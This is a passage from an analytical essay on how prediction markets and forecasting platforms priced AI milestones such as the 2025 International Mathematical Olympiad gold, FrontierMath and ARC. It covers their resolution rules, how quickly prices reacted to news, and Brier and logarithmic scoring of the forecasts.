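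The essay also makes it possible to check whether this doubt was large enough to explain the price. Its author, Greg Burnham, gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, on the condition that Google released its results at all. If reasoning models had no chance of their own, a price of 45% would imply the following chance of a release:

45% / 70% = 64%.

A price of 26% would imply only 37%. Both figures are rough. Burnham ignored the time limit because he cared about whether an AI could solve the problems at all, but both main markets required the AI to finish within the contestants' time limit, so some of the missing 36% in early July would reflect doubt about speed. He also suspected that his 70% was too low, because Google would be more likely to publish a good result than a bad one. If so, the implied chance of a release would be even lower.

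A 36% chance that Google would stay silent or run out of time seems fair for early July, and a price in the forties was a sensible forecast given what the public knew. The later fall to 26% is harder to defend. A fall from 50% to 26% is justified only if the week's news was nearly three times as likely when no gold medal was coming as when one was. MathArena's low scores for public models were part of that news, but the trader who reported the fall attributed it to the silence.

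The companies working with the olympiad had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July, according to a message that Samin published and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Any company that took part officially would therefore have been silent on 18 July, whether or not it had a gold. Traders drew a reasonable but wrong conclusion from that silence, since they could hardly have known about the agreement, which became widely known only after OpenAI's announcement.

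Traders also didn't know that, about two months before the contest, the organisers had invited OpenAI to take part in a version that required proofs in a formal language. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. A trader who learned this in May would probably have concluded that OpenAI was not going to compete, and this would have pushed the price down further.

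Even forecasters with full access to OpenAI might not have done much better before the summer. Brown wrote that the result came from recent techniques and surprised many of the company's own researchers. Alexander Wei, who led the work, recalled that in 2021 his doctoral supervisor, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH test and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

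Doubt about entry and reporting fits the prices better than the other explanation does, because it can explain why they fell while test scores were rising. It fits the comments less well, because the sellers who gave reasons in June and July mostly doubted, wrongly, that AI could solve the problems in time.

### Five manageable problems and a very hard one

OpenAI's and Google's models solved the same five problems and scored 35 points each, exactly the cutoff for gold. The start-up Harmonic also solved those five, with a system that writes formal proofs, as AlphaProof does. Willison noted that only 6 of the 630 human contestants earned full marks on the sixth problem and 55 others earned any points on it. According to Wei, OpenAI's model detected that it had no correct solution to that problem and submitted none.

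Burnham had expected a gold to come from AlphaProof. He gave a 60% chance to some language model solving at least three problems, and a 5% chance to one solving either of the two hardest problems, the third and the sixth, or finding a creative solution to any problem. Any five of the six problems include the third or the sixth, so his forecast implied at most a 5% chance of the two models' five complete solutions.

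In a second essay, published on 7 August, he argued that the gold nevertheless showed little about new abilities. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team (not the Chen behind the Manifold market). A normal paper has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the first five problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other paper since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems since then were as hard as the sixth.

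AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five at the 2025 olympiad. Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. The olympiad had no problems between "medium" and what Evan Chen calls "brutal", so the new models couldn't show what they could do in that range. The result would have been much more informative if the sixth problem had been rated 40.

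The third problem was supposed to be one of the two hard ones. It concerns functions that satisfy a divisibility condition for every pair of positive whole numbers. A solver can work out almost everything about the function by substituting pairs of numbers, especially primes. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years. OpenAI's and Google's proofs used the same approach as the human ones.

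On the first problem, about sunny lines, the models worked in a less human way. The points form a triangle, and the lines along its three sides are never sunny. If *n* is at least 4, one of the *n* lines has to run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle and the same number of sunny lines, so it is enough to examine *n* = 3. Evan Chen's solution explains this reduction in one sentence, while both models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thinks they couldn't picture the smaller triangle and had to use symbols instead. No publicly available model that MathArena tested solved the problem, although it was the easiest of the six for people.

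He did see progress in reliability. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five proofs were free of gaps, even though no computer could check them automatically. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, he admitted that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

His argument also matters for judging the price. Suppose the models could reliably solve easy and medium problems but no hard ones. On a normal paper they would have earned 28 points for four complete solutions, which was enough for gold in three of the previous ten years. Even a trader who knew exactly how good these models were might have put the chance of gold at only 30 or 40%. Nobody could observe how the models would do on an ordinary hard problem, so they may have been better than that. But the easy paper certainly helped, and a forecaster could not have counted on it.

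### How the Manifold markets ended

Traders in Chen's market had long worried about how Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other judge, would rule. Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold only that the two of them would probably work out how their debate had ended and, he hoped, write it up. Christiano then published detailed conditions. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) mentioned them in June, so he can't have fitted them to the result.

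OpenAI's and Google's results met the conditions fairly clearly. Christiano kept his terms from 2022 and spelled out two more points. The AI could write many candidate proofs and choose among them itself, but it had to settle on one per problem. Its developers could not change the system after seeing the problems.

He could not verify the last condition from outside, so he promised to give a company the benefit of the doubt if its attempt took place within a week of the contest. OpenAI announced its result three days after the exam, and Google five days after.

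OpenAI's score was the most open to doubt, because the company had chosen the markers. Tao declined to comment on results that companies had reported themselves without disclosing their methods in advance. He compared such results to those of an olympiad team whose leader gives the students extra days, rewrites the questions, submits only the best of six solutions or quietly withdraws the team if it does badly. But Christiano had said he expected companies to mark their own work and would accept any defensible result. And the market didn't depend on OpenAI's score, because the olympiad's own coordinators had marked Google's.

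One holder of Yes shares in Chen's market later reported making a profit of 106 mana and ranking 537th among its top traders. Manifold publishes these rankings for resolved markets, so this is good indirect evidence that the market resolved Yes. Although no AI had solved the hardest problem, the gold also settled the 2022 disagreement in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had.

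The smaller market on the 2025 olympiad should have resolved Yes as well. It required a report from reliable publications by 20 August and banned internet access, and both companies met these terms. Google had given its model a collection of solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on olympiad mathematics, but the rules prohibited neither.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was one of two narrower markets that were more contentious. It could resolve Yes only if at least some outsiders could use the winning model before the contest, because the market's creator wanted to prevent information about the problems from reaching the model. OpenAI's model didn't qualify because it was experimental and unreleased, and Google had yet to give its version even to trusted testers. The creator resolved the market No on 29 July, citing MathArena's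 tests, in which no public model came close to gold.

A trader objected that two researchers, Huang and Yang, had already got a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), describes a system of prompts that has a model check and improve its own solutions. In their first report, they mentioned small hints for the first two problems.

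The creator replied that anyone who knows the solutions can steer a model towards them, even without meaning to. In the extreme case, someone could put the full solution in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. As a better test, the creator proposed running the same models with the exact same prompts on the 2026 problems. If the models reached gold or came close, the creator would admit the error and pay every Yes bettor twice what they would have won.

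This was a sensible standard. Huang and Yang correctly argue that models released before the contest can't have trained on its problems, but this doesn't answer the objection that the people who wrote the prompts could have known the solutions. The trader's complaint still had some merit, because the market's rules didn't specify how much help a user could give. The trader also asked for more time, since others might soon find better prompts for older models.

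The same paper caused an argument in Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. The market's rules allowed attempts after the problems were public, as long as someone claimed a gold by 1 September. One trader, who admitted to having a stake in the outcome, thought the result should be disqualified unless the software around the model had been announced before the contest. The price was 12% in early July, according to an earlier copy on Manifold, and 5% during the argument. The market had only 19 traders, so its price is weak evidence of what the wider crowd believed, but those who stayed evidently expected a No.

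### Why the real-money markets were lower

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade event contracts for dollars, ran a market called *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*. A Yes share cost 30 cents in about April, when total trading had reached $88,019. Other money markets were also near 30% that spring, while Manifold was at about 70%. Under the rules, the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO prize, would decide the outcome.

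Polymarket's much larger contract relied on the same two projects, the Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize. According to Struct, its volume reached $1 million across 929 traders. The first line of its rules requires only a gold medal by "any AI", but OpenAI's and Google's closed systems could not qualify because the Grand Challenge requires publication and the AIMO prize focuses on open models.

In the last recorded trades, Yes shares sold for 0.1 cents and No shares for 99.9, so traders had no real doubt that the contract would end No, even though two companies had announced gold-medal scores months earlier. The olympiad's coordinators had certified Google's score, which seems to satisfy the contract's first line, but they were not among its named sources. It was also debatable whether any AI had "got" a medal, since none had entered the student contest. Scientific American's *AI Took on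 the Math Olympiad* called the AI tests a "sideshow".

The two groups were betting on different events, and both could be right, so the gap between 70% and 30% is almost no evidence of whether real money makes traders more cautious. Someone who bought Yes on Manifold and No on Polymarket before the contest would have won both bets.

If anything, the real-money price looks too high. Any system that won one of the two prizes would presumably have counted as a gold on Manifold too. Taken together, the prices of 30% and 70% imply that if an AI won gold at all, the chance of a win that the prize bodies would recognise was

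30% / 70% = 43%.

That is generous, because the leading candidates, Google and OpenAI, were unlikely to publish their best systems before the contest. Many real-money traders may have missed the condition, or hoped that whoever settled the contract would overlook it.

Confusion about open models also affected how people described the forecasts afterwards. One list that circulated after OpenAI's announcement gave the median date predicted each July for an AI gold: 2043 in 2021, 2029 in 2022, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. It ended with 2025 as the "final result". The wording and dates match Metaculus question 6728, which required an open-source model and had not resolved. The medians show how quickly expectations changed, but the 2025 entry refers to a different event from the one they forecast.

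### The 2026 contract

Polymarket opened a new contract for 2026 on 12 November 2025, with the same wording and the same two sources. Its traders seem to have learned little from the old one. Trades listed on Struct show that they paid 57 to 82 cents for a Yes share during one month in the spring. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists a price of 82 cents in about June, when only 99 people had traded and the volume was about $6,000.

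That July, Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's models earned full marks on the olympiad problems. If the contract had depended on the score, its price would have risen almost to 100 cents. According to Orrery's *The market moved*, the price was 57 cents around late July and had fallen much further by around August. A mirrored copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows 15% at the top of the page and 22% further down, with a total volume of $10,014.

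The most likely explanation is that buyers in the spring were going by the contract's title. When a perfect score came and the contract stayed open, they or later traders learned that the score alone wasn't enough. The market was also tiny, with most of the listed trades worth less than $50, so a few people could have moved the price a long way in either direction. The contract runs until 31 December 2026 and can still pay out if either prize body recognises a winner before then.

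## How quickly prices moved when results came in

Traders in Polymarket's 2026 olympiad contract seem to have taken weeks to realize that a perfect score had not settled the contract. Manifold's traders reacted faster to at least some of the 2024 and 2025 results, though the surviving evidence often gives only an upper limit on their reaction time.

### How to measure a reaction

Three numbers describe how a market price responds to a result. The first is the price just before the result becomes public, whether through a leak or the official announcement. The second is the half-time, the time the price takes to cover half the distance to the level where it settles. The third is the reversal, the part of the initial move that traders later undo. If a price jumps from 20% to 80% within ten minutes of some news and settles at 60% a few days later, the eventual move is 40 points and the half-time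 is under ten minutes. The reversal is 20 of the first 60 points, an overshoot that the half-time doesn't show.

The settled price should be from about a week after the news, before too many other events have affected it. It should also be from before the market resolves, because whoever closes the market makes the final move to 0% or 100%.

Measuring a half-time, the time a price takes to make half its move after the news, requires frequent prices. Manifold's list of bets and Polymarket's price service supply these, and Metaculus's graph of the community prediction serves the same purpose. A saved copy of a page gives only an upper limit. If the price had already made half its move when the page was saved, the half-time is no longer than the time between the news and the copy.

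The number in an X post's address encodes when it was posted, so a post announcing a result can show when the market's reaction began, to within a second. Dividing that number by 2²², dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* linked to the post in which Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's gold. Its number gives 1752911432361, or 07:50:32 UTC on 19 July 2025. The last bet before that time gives a better measure of the price before the result than the last bet before midnight UTC, which leaves out almost eight hours of trading.

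The table applies these measures to Austin Chen's olympiad market.

| News | Price before | Price after | Longest likely half-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's silver, 25 July 2024 | about 40% | 69% | 8 hours |
| o3, 20 December 2024 | about 70% | 85% | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's gold, 19 July 2025 | 26% to 45% | 93% | 2 days |
| Google's gold, 21 July 2025 | about 93% | resolved Yes | unknown |

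### The leak of July 2024

Traders first heard about AlphaProof's silver-medal score from an online article that its publisher retracted, and then from Google's own announcement. Manifold's price chart marks a 20-point rise beside a trader's comment calling the article "possibly wrong, possibly embargo-breaking", and another 30-point rise beside a link to the announcement. The two reports probably caused these rises, since both were important news and it's hard to think of another cause for jumps this large. The marks alone don't establish cause, because the same chart marks a seven-point rise beside a question about who was testing o3-mini, which contained no news.

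The two jumps also give a rough estimate of how much traders trusted the article. Suppose they expected the price to rise 50 points if the story was true and not to move if it was false. A rise of 20 points then implies that they gave the story a 20/50 = 40% chance of being true. If Google's announcement was better than the article had suggested, they must have put the chance above 40%. Their caution was reasonable, because a publisher may retract a story for being wrong or for appearing too early, and only the second reason would have supported a higher price.

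Because of the leak, the half-time depends on when the clock starts. If it starts at the article, the price had to rise 25 points to get halfway. It did so only after Google's announcement, five points into the second jump. The half-time is then slightly longer than the gap between the article and the announcement, and only the list of bets could show how long that was.

The price moved within hours of the announcement. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had helped to judge AlphaProof's solutions, had posted about them on X by 16:24 UTC on 25 July. *Deepmind* (Guuber, 2024) summarised the announcement on the programming site Codeforces at 19:26, which is 16:26 UTC if the site was using Moscow time. By 23:47 UTC at the latest, a commenter on *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gave the market price as 69%. If Google's announcement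 came shortly before Gowers's post, the price made its whole second jump in under eight hours. It was still about 70% in September.

Traders bought while people were still arguing about what AlphaProof had done. The same commenter repeated a claim that humans had given the system the answers to three problems, so that it only had to prove them. That would have been a serious weakness, since finding the answer is often a good part of solving an olympiad problem. Gowers explained that the system had found the answers itself, but not until 14:15 UTC the next day, more than 14 hours after the price had reached 69%.

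Another commenter was waiting for the scientific paper. *Nature* published it in November 2025, according to Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025). That was almost sixteen months after the announcement and four months after OpenAI and Google won gold.

### The reaction to o3

OpenAI's announcement of 20 December 2024 affected forecasts of all three milestones, but the surviving copies of the markets are too far apart in time to show how quickly. Chen's market rose from about 70% to 85% by early January, so half of the rise took at most about three weeks. Later that month the price fell to 82%, reversing a fifth of the rise.

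The AI Digest survey's median on FrontierMath rose sharply after the announcement, but different people answered before and after it, so the rise doesn't measure how quickly forecasters reacted.

### Two golds in three days

Wei posted shortly before 1 a.m. California time on a Saturday. Many American traders were probably asleep, so a half-time of several hours would not necessarily mean that they doubted the result.

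A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that Chen's market had "jumped up to 93%". The comment has no surviving date, but it mentions only OpenAI's result, so it probably predates Google's announcement two days later. The price before the news is uncertain, but on either estimate, traders moved most of the way to certainty on OpenAI's word. If the price started at 45%, the jump covered 48 of the remaining 55 points, or 87%. If it started at 26%, the jump covered 67 of 74 points, or 91%.

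Prices could move quickly partly because the announcement addressed the points that Paul Christiano's terms left most open to doubt. His terms on Manifold gave an AI 4.5 hours for each day's three problems and set out what he would assume if a company reported its times incompletely. If the company reported almost no time for one problem, two hours for another, and nothing for the third, he would assume that the system had split its 4.5 hours equally between the two slower problems, at 2.25 hours each. He would then accept the two-hour solution but reject a three-hour one. If the company gave no times and the method seemed to need a lot of computation, he would assume that the system had run over the limit.

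OpenAI announced that the model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, according to the text Willison reproduced, so traders had no unreported times to argue about.

The remaining seven points probably reflected doubt about the marking, since OpenAI had chosen the markers and its model had scored exactly the cutoff for gold. Losing one mark on any of the five proofs would have put it below that. A sceptic in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* accepted that the performance was roughly real but thought fairer judges might have taken off enough points to deny it the medal. Christiano had already written that he did not want to quibble over six points or seven, so traders who knew his terms had less reason to worry about strict marking. According to a later reply under his original post, he confirmed the result and the market resolved Yes.

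When Google DeepMind (2025) announced its officially marked score on 21 July, the price in Chen's market could rise by only about seven more points. The news was also not entirely new. One commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* had already written, without giving a link, that DeepMind researchers seemed to have tacitly confirmed a gold medal on X, and another was expecting Google's results. A flat price on 21 July would therefore not mean that traders had ignored Google.

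Google's score mattered more to the 16 traders in Manifold's *Google beats OpenAI in the IMO 2025?*, which stood at 48% in a copy from about 26 July. This looks like complete uncertainty, five days after both companies had reported 35 points. But the market paid half for a tie, so its correct price was 50%. A second market on the same contest, in which a tie counted as No, stood at 2%. If both prices were consistent, the chance that traders gave to a tie was

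(48% − 2%) / 0.5 = 92%.

They had evidently taken in both results and were only waiting for someone to resolve the market.

Manifold also had a market on whether a model published before the contest would win gold. The news should not have moved its price, because OpenAI's and Google's systems were not public before the contest. The price was 12% in early July and 9% in the copy from about 26 July, so the headlines do not seem to have raised it for long. This is weak evidence that traders read the rules, since only nine people had traded there before the results, for a total of 391 mana.

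### Was anyone trading on inside information?

The retracted article is the only documented leak that clearly moved an olympiad price. In July 2025, people at OpenAI and Google knew about their golds before the public did, and some of them could have bought Yes shares. But one trader recalls that the price fell in the week before OpenAI's announcement. A few informed people may still have bought shares, but selling by other traders would have outweighed their purchases.

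Some Manifold traders do act on inside knowledge. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* discusses a market where they gave away a public statement on AI risk before its publication. Commenters disagreed about whether the market deserved credit for a prediction. Either way, a price that moves before an announcement makes the measured reaction afterwards look smaller.

### Why some prices lag

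Unclear rules can delay a price movement even when nobody disputes the result. In the autumn of 2024, a trader on Manifold asked Chen what he would do if everyone agreed that an AI had won gold, but nobody knew how long it had taken and neither judge had made a statement. The reply was that it might be best to wait for more information. In that case, someone who bought at 93% would have had to leave mana in the market for an unknown time to gain seven points.

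Thin trading can make a price move very quickly or very slowly. In a market with 391 mana of total trading, one person could move the price a long way at once, but the price could also stay out of date for weeks if nobody was watching. By contrast, a bet of 5,000 mana moved Chen's market by only one point in January 2025, so a large change in its price required many traders or one with a lot of mana.

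The delay on Metaculus has a different source, since a forecast changes only when its author returns to update it. If the roughly 17 forecasters needed to shift the open-source olympiad forecast returned one a day, the shift would take more than two weeks, even if they had all understood the news within the hour. On Manifold, a single trader who understood the news could have started to move the price immediately. The Metaculus ARC question whose forecast was still 2026 after o3 is not an example of this delay, since its rules must have excluded o3's result.

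How the real-money traders reacted on 19 July is still unknown. Struct's page for Polymarket's olympiad contract gives a total of 7,740 trades but shows only the latest 25, from long after the result. Polymarket's minute-by-minute prices could show whether people rushed to buy Yes when they saw the headlines. If they did, the price must have later lost the entire gain because of the contract's settlement rules.

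### Buying before reading the rules

One trader bought Yes in Ryan Greenblatt's ARC market before reading about its cost limit, and described the loss on Manifold as a "punishment". The correct price for a success before 2025 was close to zero, so any rise from such purchases was a quick move in the wrong direction. That rise would look like an impressive reaction to the news if it were judged only by its half-time.

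The rules were unclear about private models, so on 20 December a trader who wanted certainty before buying would have had to wait months, while others could buy within seconds.

A trader in another Manifold market, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics (the programming counterpart of the mathematics contest), made a different mistake. The trader expected some members of the public to get access to o3 in time to test it on the contest's problems. OpenAI did not release it soon enough, and the trader sold, admitting to having "jumped the gun". While the market was open, its creator had also replaced a requirement that the AI be public before the contest with a ban on training with the contest's data, and had offered to compensate anyone who had traded under the old rules. A jump in that market's price could therefore have come from the rule change instead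 of from o3.

The same trader was still pleased to have bought Yes shares at under 10% in November and early December. At that price, a buyer who holds to the end needs to be right only about one time in ten to make a profit, and one who sells after a burst of enthusiasm can profit even if the market resolves No. Checking the rules becomes more important as the price rises. At 80%, a buyer who misread them loses eight times as much per share as at 10%, and could have gained only 20 points. The trader who ignored ARC-AGI-2's ban on closed models was lucky that the price had not moved on Grok 4's score and there was still time to sell.

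## Scoring the forecasts: was progress underpredicted again?

A trader can profit from a bad forecast by selling in time, so profits are a poor measure of how good the forecasts were. Two standard formulas compare a probability directly with what happened.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 77% for an event that happened scores (0.77 − 1)² ≈ 0.05. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so any score above 0.25 is worse than answering 50%.

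The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A probability of 77% scores ln 0.77 = −0.26. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. Some texts, such as *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), reverse the sign. Here are both scores for five forecasts of the olympiad gold.

| Forecaster and date | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
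|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, end of January 2025 | 77% | 0.05 | −0.26 |
| Manifold, early July 2025 | 44% | 0.31 | −0.82 |
| Manifold, mid-July 2025, from one trader's memory | 26% | 0.55 | −1.35 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |

The two rules differ most for extreme forecasts. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so the superforecasters score only slightly worse than the experts. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, and a forecast of 0.1% would have scored −6.9. Halving the probability of something that then happens always lowers the logarithmic score by 0.69, which is the "bit" between Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%.

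A simpler rule would score each forecaster by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, but it would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die. The chance of a six is about 17%, but under this rule a forecaster who says 5% scores 0.80 on average, while one who honestly says 17% scores 0.72. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the honest answer does best on average.

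Average scores also depend on which questions people answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the expected Brier score of someone who knows only how often a type of event happens. It is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A platform with mostly unlikely events will therefore look more accurate than one with mostly close contests, even if its users are no more skilled. This helps explain why the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts almost equally accurate over 38 questions, even though the superforecasters did much worse on AI. Under the Brier score, even the 2.3% forecast would add only 0.025 to an average over 38 questions.

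### The verdict depends on the date

In the smaller olympiad market, the Brier score was 0.05 at the end of January and 0.38 on 9 July, so someone could make the crowd look accurate or inaccurate by choosing the date.

Averaging the Brier score over time avoids that choice. The average from 31 January to 19 July is 0.14 if each price held until the next copy of the market, and 0.17 if the price fell in a straight line between copies. These averages assume that the April copy dates from the middle of the month and the early July copy from the 3rd. Either way, traders did better than a coin toss over the whole period but worse than one in the last weeks, when they had the most information.

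Metaculus averages scores over a question's full planned duration, and if the question ends early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could game a question about whether something will happen before 2030. Such a question can end early only with a Yes, so they could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecast later.

The rule has an odd effect on the question about when an AI would reach 85% on ARC. Metaculus lists a score of 0.4 for the crowd, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and the best possible score is 183. That looks dreadful. But the question was due to stay open until the end of 2199, and o3 ended it after 149 days, or 0.23% of its planned life. A perfect forecast would have scored only

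183 × 0.0023 = 0.42.

The crowd's forecast scored close to the maximum while the question was open, even though its median was a year and a half too late. The chance baseline is a flat distribution over a range that ran to 2199, so any forecast centred on the next few years easily beats it. A score like this can't show whether forecasters expected progress too early or too late.

### Measuring direction and size

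A test-score forecast underpredicted progress if its median was below the actual result. The survey's FrontierMath median before o3 was about 31 points too low, and the Metaculus median in February 2025 was 25 points too high. A date forecast underpredicted progress if its median was later than the actual date, and the ARC median was 565 days late.

Another test is whether the result fell inside the range that forecasters gave. The ARC date fell outside the middle half of the Metaculus distribution, but that should happen half the time, so it means little alone. The AI Digest survey is a better test because respondents gave 80% intervals. Epoch AI's figures for the five benchmarks show that, in total, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the result. Epoch later corrected the OSWorld result, so that benchmark's share may be out of date, but the total without it is still 80%.

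The same forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the intervals contained it.

Yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence of whether forecasters tended to guess too low or too high. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% was "too low", including a sensible 77%. Small errors on these questions in the table should therefore count for almost nothing.

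| Timing | Question | Date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range | Olympiad gold by 2025 | February 2022 | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky 16% | Yes | Low by 92 and 84 points |
| Long-range | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes | Low by 98 and 91 points |
| Long-range | Date of 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | 2024, before o3 | Metaculus: July 2026 | December 2024 | 565 days late |
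| Long-range | Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | December 2024, before o3 | Survey: about 10% | 40.7% | Low by about 31 points |
| Long-range | ARC grand prize by end of 2025 | Mid-December 2024 | Manifold: 49% | No | High by 49 points |
| Long-range | ARC-AGI-2 winning score in 2025 | 2025, undated | Manifold: 41.5% | 24.0% | High by 17 points |
| Long-range | FrontierMath above 85% before 2027 | About September 2025 | Manifold: 33% | 87% in 2026, on the revised test | Low by 67 points |
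| Just after o3 | Olympiad gold in 2025 | January 2025 | Manifold: 77% | Yes | Low by 23 points |
| Just after o3 | Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | By 20 January 2025 | Survey: about 50% | 40.7% | High by about 10 points |
| Just after o3 | Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | February 2025 | Manifold: about 56% | 40.7% | High by about 15 points |
| Just after o3 | Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | February 2025 | Metaculus: 65.7% | 40.7% | High by 25 points |
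| Just after o3 | FrontierMath above 80% in 2025 | Early 2025 | Manifold: 35% to 40% | No | High by 35 to 40 points |
| Just before the result | ARC winning score in 2024 | November 2024 | Good Judgment Open: 55% to 70% | 53.5% | High by at least 1.5 points |
| Just before the result | Olympiad gold in 2025 | 9 July 2025 | Manifold: 38% | Yes | Low by 62 points |
| Just before the result | Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | Late October 2025 | Manifold: below 35% | 40.7% | Low by more than 5 points |
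| Just before the result | ARC-AGI-2 winning score in 2025 | November 2025 | Good Judgment Open: 54% on the correct band | 24.0% | None |

The table leaves out the forecasts of an open-source gold and the real-money olympiad contracts, because their rules describe a different event.

Most of the long-range forecasts were too low, but the two about prize contests were too high. All four FrontierMath forecasts made just after o3 were also too high. The forecasts made just before a result were not consistently too high or too low.

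### Do forecasters underestimate what AI can do?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that forecasters underpredict AI progress, and that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". If so, forecasts on every platform should be too low, regardless of recent news. The 2022 olympiad forecasts, the survey, and the pre-o3 Metaculus ARC question fit this pattern, but the FrontierMath forecasts made after o3 do not.

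It is also doubtful that the paper's account of ARC fits these crowds. According to the paper, the slow rise in scores led many people to expect that real progress would take years. Some surely did, but just before o3, Manifold's traders gave the grand prize an even chance of being won, which was too optimistic.

The record also does not support the paper's claim that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters, and knowing about machine learning seems to have helped. In the 2022 tournament, the experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four AI questions. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Steinhardt's contests, where his own forecasts came much closer than Hypermind's.

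The evidence better fits the narrower claim that people underestimate progress on tests where scores are still near zero, as they did with MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath before o3. Traders expected too much progress on ARC-AGI-2, which also started near zero, but they were forecasting a contest that excluded the strongest models.

### Do they misjudge what companies attempt and publish?

On this view, forecasters have a fair idea of what AI can do but can't tell whether a company will enter a contest, pay for a large run or report the score. Their errors should then be large, in either direction, when the outcome depends on such a decision, and small when companies routinely take part.

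The olympiad price in July 2025 is the best case that progress was underpredicted. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, which introduces an interview with the team, three people did the work in a two-month sprint. That puts the start around mid-May, counting back from the contest. The project may not have existed in April, when the price was 69%. The price kept falling while the team worked, but a three-person project leaves few traces for outsiders to find.

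The survey's largest benchmark miss after FrontierMath's early forecasts seems to fit too. It was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where respondents forecast a score of 62% and the actual score was 82%. Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would invite scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this is one of two likely reasons for the miss. The other is that respondents reasoned about how hard the test was instead of extending the trend.

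But half of the 20-point miss may come from an outdated number in the question. The survey gave the best score so far as 35%, and Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, while the actual gain from the true starting score was 37. On FrontierMath, by contrast, the starting score was too high.

Three other survey questions asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three resolved Yes, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question. Epoch argues that overestimating OpenAI's reluctance to report higher risk should have lowered all three forecasts. It concludes that the weapons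 forecast was low mainly because respondents underestimated the models' ability to help non-experts.

Company decisions can't explain the early FrontierMath forecasts either, because a company with a high score on a famous mathematics test had good reason to announce it. Christiano also based his 8% on what he thought AI could solve, and the traders who explained why they sold in June and July 2025 mostly doubted the models. They had public evidence to the contrary. In Epoch AI's essay on the contest, Burnham recalls arguing in March that models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve the US olympiad problems and could probably do so with minor improvements.

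### Do they overreact to the latest result?

If they do, forecasts should be too high after a major success and too low after a quiet period. The FrontierMath medians fit this pattern closely, since they were too high early in 2025 and too low by October.

Some of that swing was reasonable, because Epoch's lower measurements replaced OpenAI's and traders in October had only two months left.

The olympiad fits the overreaction explanation less well. Prices rose after AlphaProof's silver-medal score and after o3, and an AI did win gold. The mistake was the later fall, much of which came while test scores were rising, so traders were moving against the latest results. If the companies' silence counts as the latest news, then overreacting to news and misjudging the companies would both have led to the same fall, and the olympiad isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

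Underestimated capability is the best-fitting explanation for the forecasts made before o3, company decisions for the July 2025 olympiad, and overreaction for FrontierMath during 2025. There are too few results to test these explanations well, and it would be easy to invent a fourth that fits just as well.

### How much a surprise can prove

A forecaster who gives 8% to many events should see about one in twelve of them happen, and the olympiad gold could have been one of those. If the right probability in 2022 was 30%, the gold was nearly four times as likely as the 8% Christiano gave it, so the result is some evidence that he was too low. It is much weaker evidence than it feels, partly because people remember the forecasts that failed and rarely write about the ones that held up.

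Bias shows up over many questions. If a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance, about two should happen. If six happen, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of six or more is about 1%.

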